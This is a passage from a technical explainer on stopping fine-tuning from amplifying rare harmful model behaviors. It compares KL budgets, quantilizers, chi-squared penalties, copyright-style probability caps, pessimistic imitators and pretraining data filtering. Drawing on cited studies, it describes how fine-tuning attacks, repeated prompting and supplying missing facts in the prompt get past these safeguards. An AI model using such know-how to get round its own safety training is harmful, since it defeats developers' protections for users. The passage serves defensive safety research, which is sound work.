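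FRPO requires no cooperation from the person who fine-tunes the model later, but it assumes they make only a limited change. The experiments used harmless data, so they don't show how well FRPO withstands a deliberate attack.

### Capping how much likelier a reply can become

A KL budget allows a rare reply to become thousands of times as likely, as long as its probability stays small. Capping the ratio of each reply's new probability to its original probability prevents this.

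One way to impose such a cap is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor investigated in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's possible replies by reward and samples at random from a top fraction, such as the best 1 percent. With a 1 percent cutoff, no reply becomes more than 100 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million behavior can reach at most one in 10,000, even if the reward favors it. Cohen and colleagues describe quantilizers as closely related to a KL limit. The KL divergence in this example is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. Under a 4.6-nat budget without the cap, the same behavior could reach 38 percent.

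A chi-squared penalty has a similar effect. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, a 2024 paper on learning from human preferences, proposes one to stop models from exploiting errors in the learned reward. If training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence, the best model satisfies

$$\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} = \max\left\{0,\; 1 + \frac{r(y)-c}{2\beta}\right\}$$

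where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio grows in a straight line with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1, it can't exceed $1 + 1/(2\beta)$, which is 11 when $\beta = 0.05$.

The table shows what happens to a behavior that earns a reward of 1 when everything else earns 0.

| Base rate | KL penalty, $\beta = 0.05$ | Chi-squared penalty, $\beta = 0.05$ | Quantilizer, top 10% |
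|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.8% | 11 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three methods let a common behavior become universal, but only the KL penalty lets a one-in-a-million behavior become dominant. The chi-squared penalty and the quantilizer limit rare behaviors whether they are good or bad. For example, if the model finds a correct solution once in 100 tries, both methods cap its frequency at about one in ten (middle row).

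A cap also has to apply to whole replies. Suppose a developer lets each token become at most 1.1 times as likely as under the reference model. A 100-token reply can then become $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times as likely, which can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million reply to 1.4 percent. Over 200 tokens the factor is 190 million. To keep a 100-token reply within a factor of 10, the cap per token would have to be 1.023.

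Such a tight cap would rule out most useful training. A model that answers a question with the right name 20 percent of the time could improve to only 20.5 percent. If divergence were measured from the pretrained model, the cap would even block safety training, which made harmless replies to harmful requests about three times as likely in Llama-2-7B.

### Near access-freeness

Researchers have also used probability-ratio caps to protect copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a particular work. The model is $k$-near access-free on a prompt if, for every protected work, its divergence from that work's safe model is at most $k$. If the divergence is the largest log probability ratio, in nats, the model is at most $e^k$ times as likely as the safe model to copy the work.

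One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every reply the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. A passage that only one model has memorized stays unlikely, because the other model was not trained on the work it comes from. The cap on amplification depends on how much the two models' distributions overlap. If they overlap by half, no reply becomes more than twice as likely as under either model. If they overlap by 0.1 percent, as they might on long replies, the cap rises to 1,000 times.

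The same construction could limit harmful replies if the safe model had never seen the dangerous material. But a cap on each reply gives limited protection against persistent users. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying. The definition's guarantee covers a single prompt written independently of the training data, but not many prompts or a prompt derived from the ideas in a work. Likewise, if a cap keeps the chance of a harmful reply to one in 10,000, a user who asks 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting one.

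### A more cautious reference model

A pretrained model gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take, and Cohen and colleagues showed that training can exploit this. They propose measuring KL divergence from a pessimistic imitator instead of from the pretrained model. The imitator considers a set of plausible hypotheses about how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns.

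Suppose only two hypotheses about a teacher remain, and the imitator considers the first nine times as likely as the second.

| Teacher's action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Weighted average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 70% | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| Ask a question | 30% | 50% | 32% | 30% |
| Say nothing | 0% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

An ordinary imitator uses the weighted average of the probabilities, so a model that always says nothing is only 4.6 nats from it. The same model is infinitely far from the pessimistic imitator, which uses the minimum probabilities. These add up to 70 percent, and the imitator asks a person for help in the remaining 30 percent of cases.

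If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the minimum never exceeds the true probability that people take the action. Every log ratio, and therefore the KL divergence, is then at least as large when measured from the imitator as when measured from people. A model within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore guaranteed to be within 10 nats of people.

To keep the correct hypothesis in the set, the imitator ranks all hypotheses by their current probability and drops any whose probability is less than $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the correct hypothesis's initial probability, that hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$. Meeting this condition can require an extremely small $\alpha$. For example, if the shortest program that describes the people is 1,000 bits long, the correct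 hypothesis's initial probability is about one in $10^{301}$. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more hypotheses in the set, which lowers the minimum and makes the imitator ask for help more often.

Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum over all time. But the requests may never stop. The probability could fall as $1/\sqrt{t}$, for example, giving about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

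Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a practical scale, because it has to consider every computable hypothesis. Several neural networks could stand in for these hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on them where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that they cover all the relevant possibilities. Neural networks also rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, so taking their lowest estimate would usually make the action rarer without ruling it out.

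Even a perfect version would protect only against things the demonstrators never do. If they give a harmful answer one time in a million, a KL budget can amplify it as much as before. Staying close to human behavior could also limit how far the model surpasses people.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can lower the base rate by removing harmful text before pretraining. Making the behavior rarer achieves little by itself. In the two-reply model of supervised fine-tuning, making a one-in-a-million behavior a thousand times rarer only lengthens the training needed to raise its probability to 50 percent from about 15 units to 22. Filtering helps more when it also removes the knowledge behind a behavior. A model that has never learned how to grow a pathogen can't explain it even if fine-tuning makes it willing to, so an attacker has to teach it the facts.

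In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8 to 9 percent of the total. A gentler version sent some of these documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones. That step used less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

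The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When they fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, the filtered models resisted better than those with the best available safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

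The full attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and a determined attacker could easily use more computing time. The questions also tested knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make them.

Other experiments found that much less training was enough. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed the fifth of the pretraining data that was most medical. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text a one-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data needed to predict such text with the same loss as a model trained on all the data.

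| Protection | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, plus suppression during pretraining | 2,090,000 |

Unlearning here means further training that scrambles the model's internal representation of medical text. Suppression interrupts pretraining every 50 steps to lower the probability of some of the removed documents. With suppression, recovery took 20 times as much training as with filtering alone. Suppression had little effect on general text but did some damage to knowledge of biology. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so it may keep growing with model size, though nobody has tested this above one billion parameters. Even 2.09 million tokens is 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

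The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million tokens, whereas 100,000 sufficed here, partly because the two studies measured different things. A model can improve its predictions of medical text by picking up the vocabulary and style, without learning many facts, while the questions about biological threats in *Deep Ignorance* required specific knowledge. The studies also differed in subject, model size and filtering method, so neither figure is a general measure of the protection that filtering provides.

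More precise filtering seems to help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tested a model with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the filtering of individual medical tokens from the training data took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing unlearning, while undoing the filtering of whole documents took only 1.5 times as much. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, whichever method was used.

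Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a research abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning when the abstract was also in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right text may not need the model's help to use it.

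Filtering also works less well against harmful behaviors that require no special knowledge, such as insulting users or encouraging a crime. It mainly lowers their base rate, which gives little protection, and an attacker needs only a few examples to restore them.
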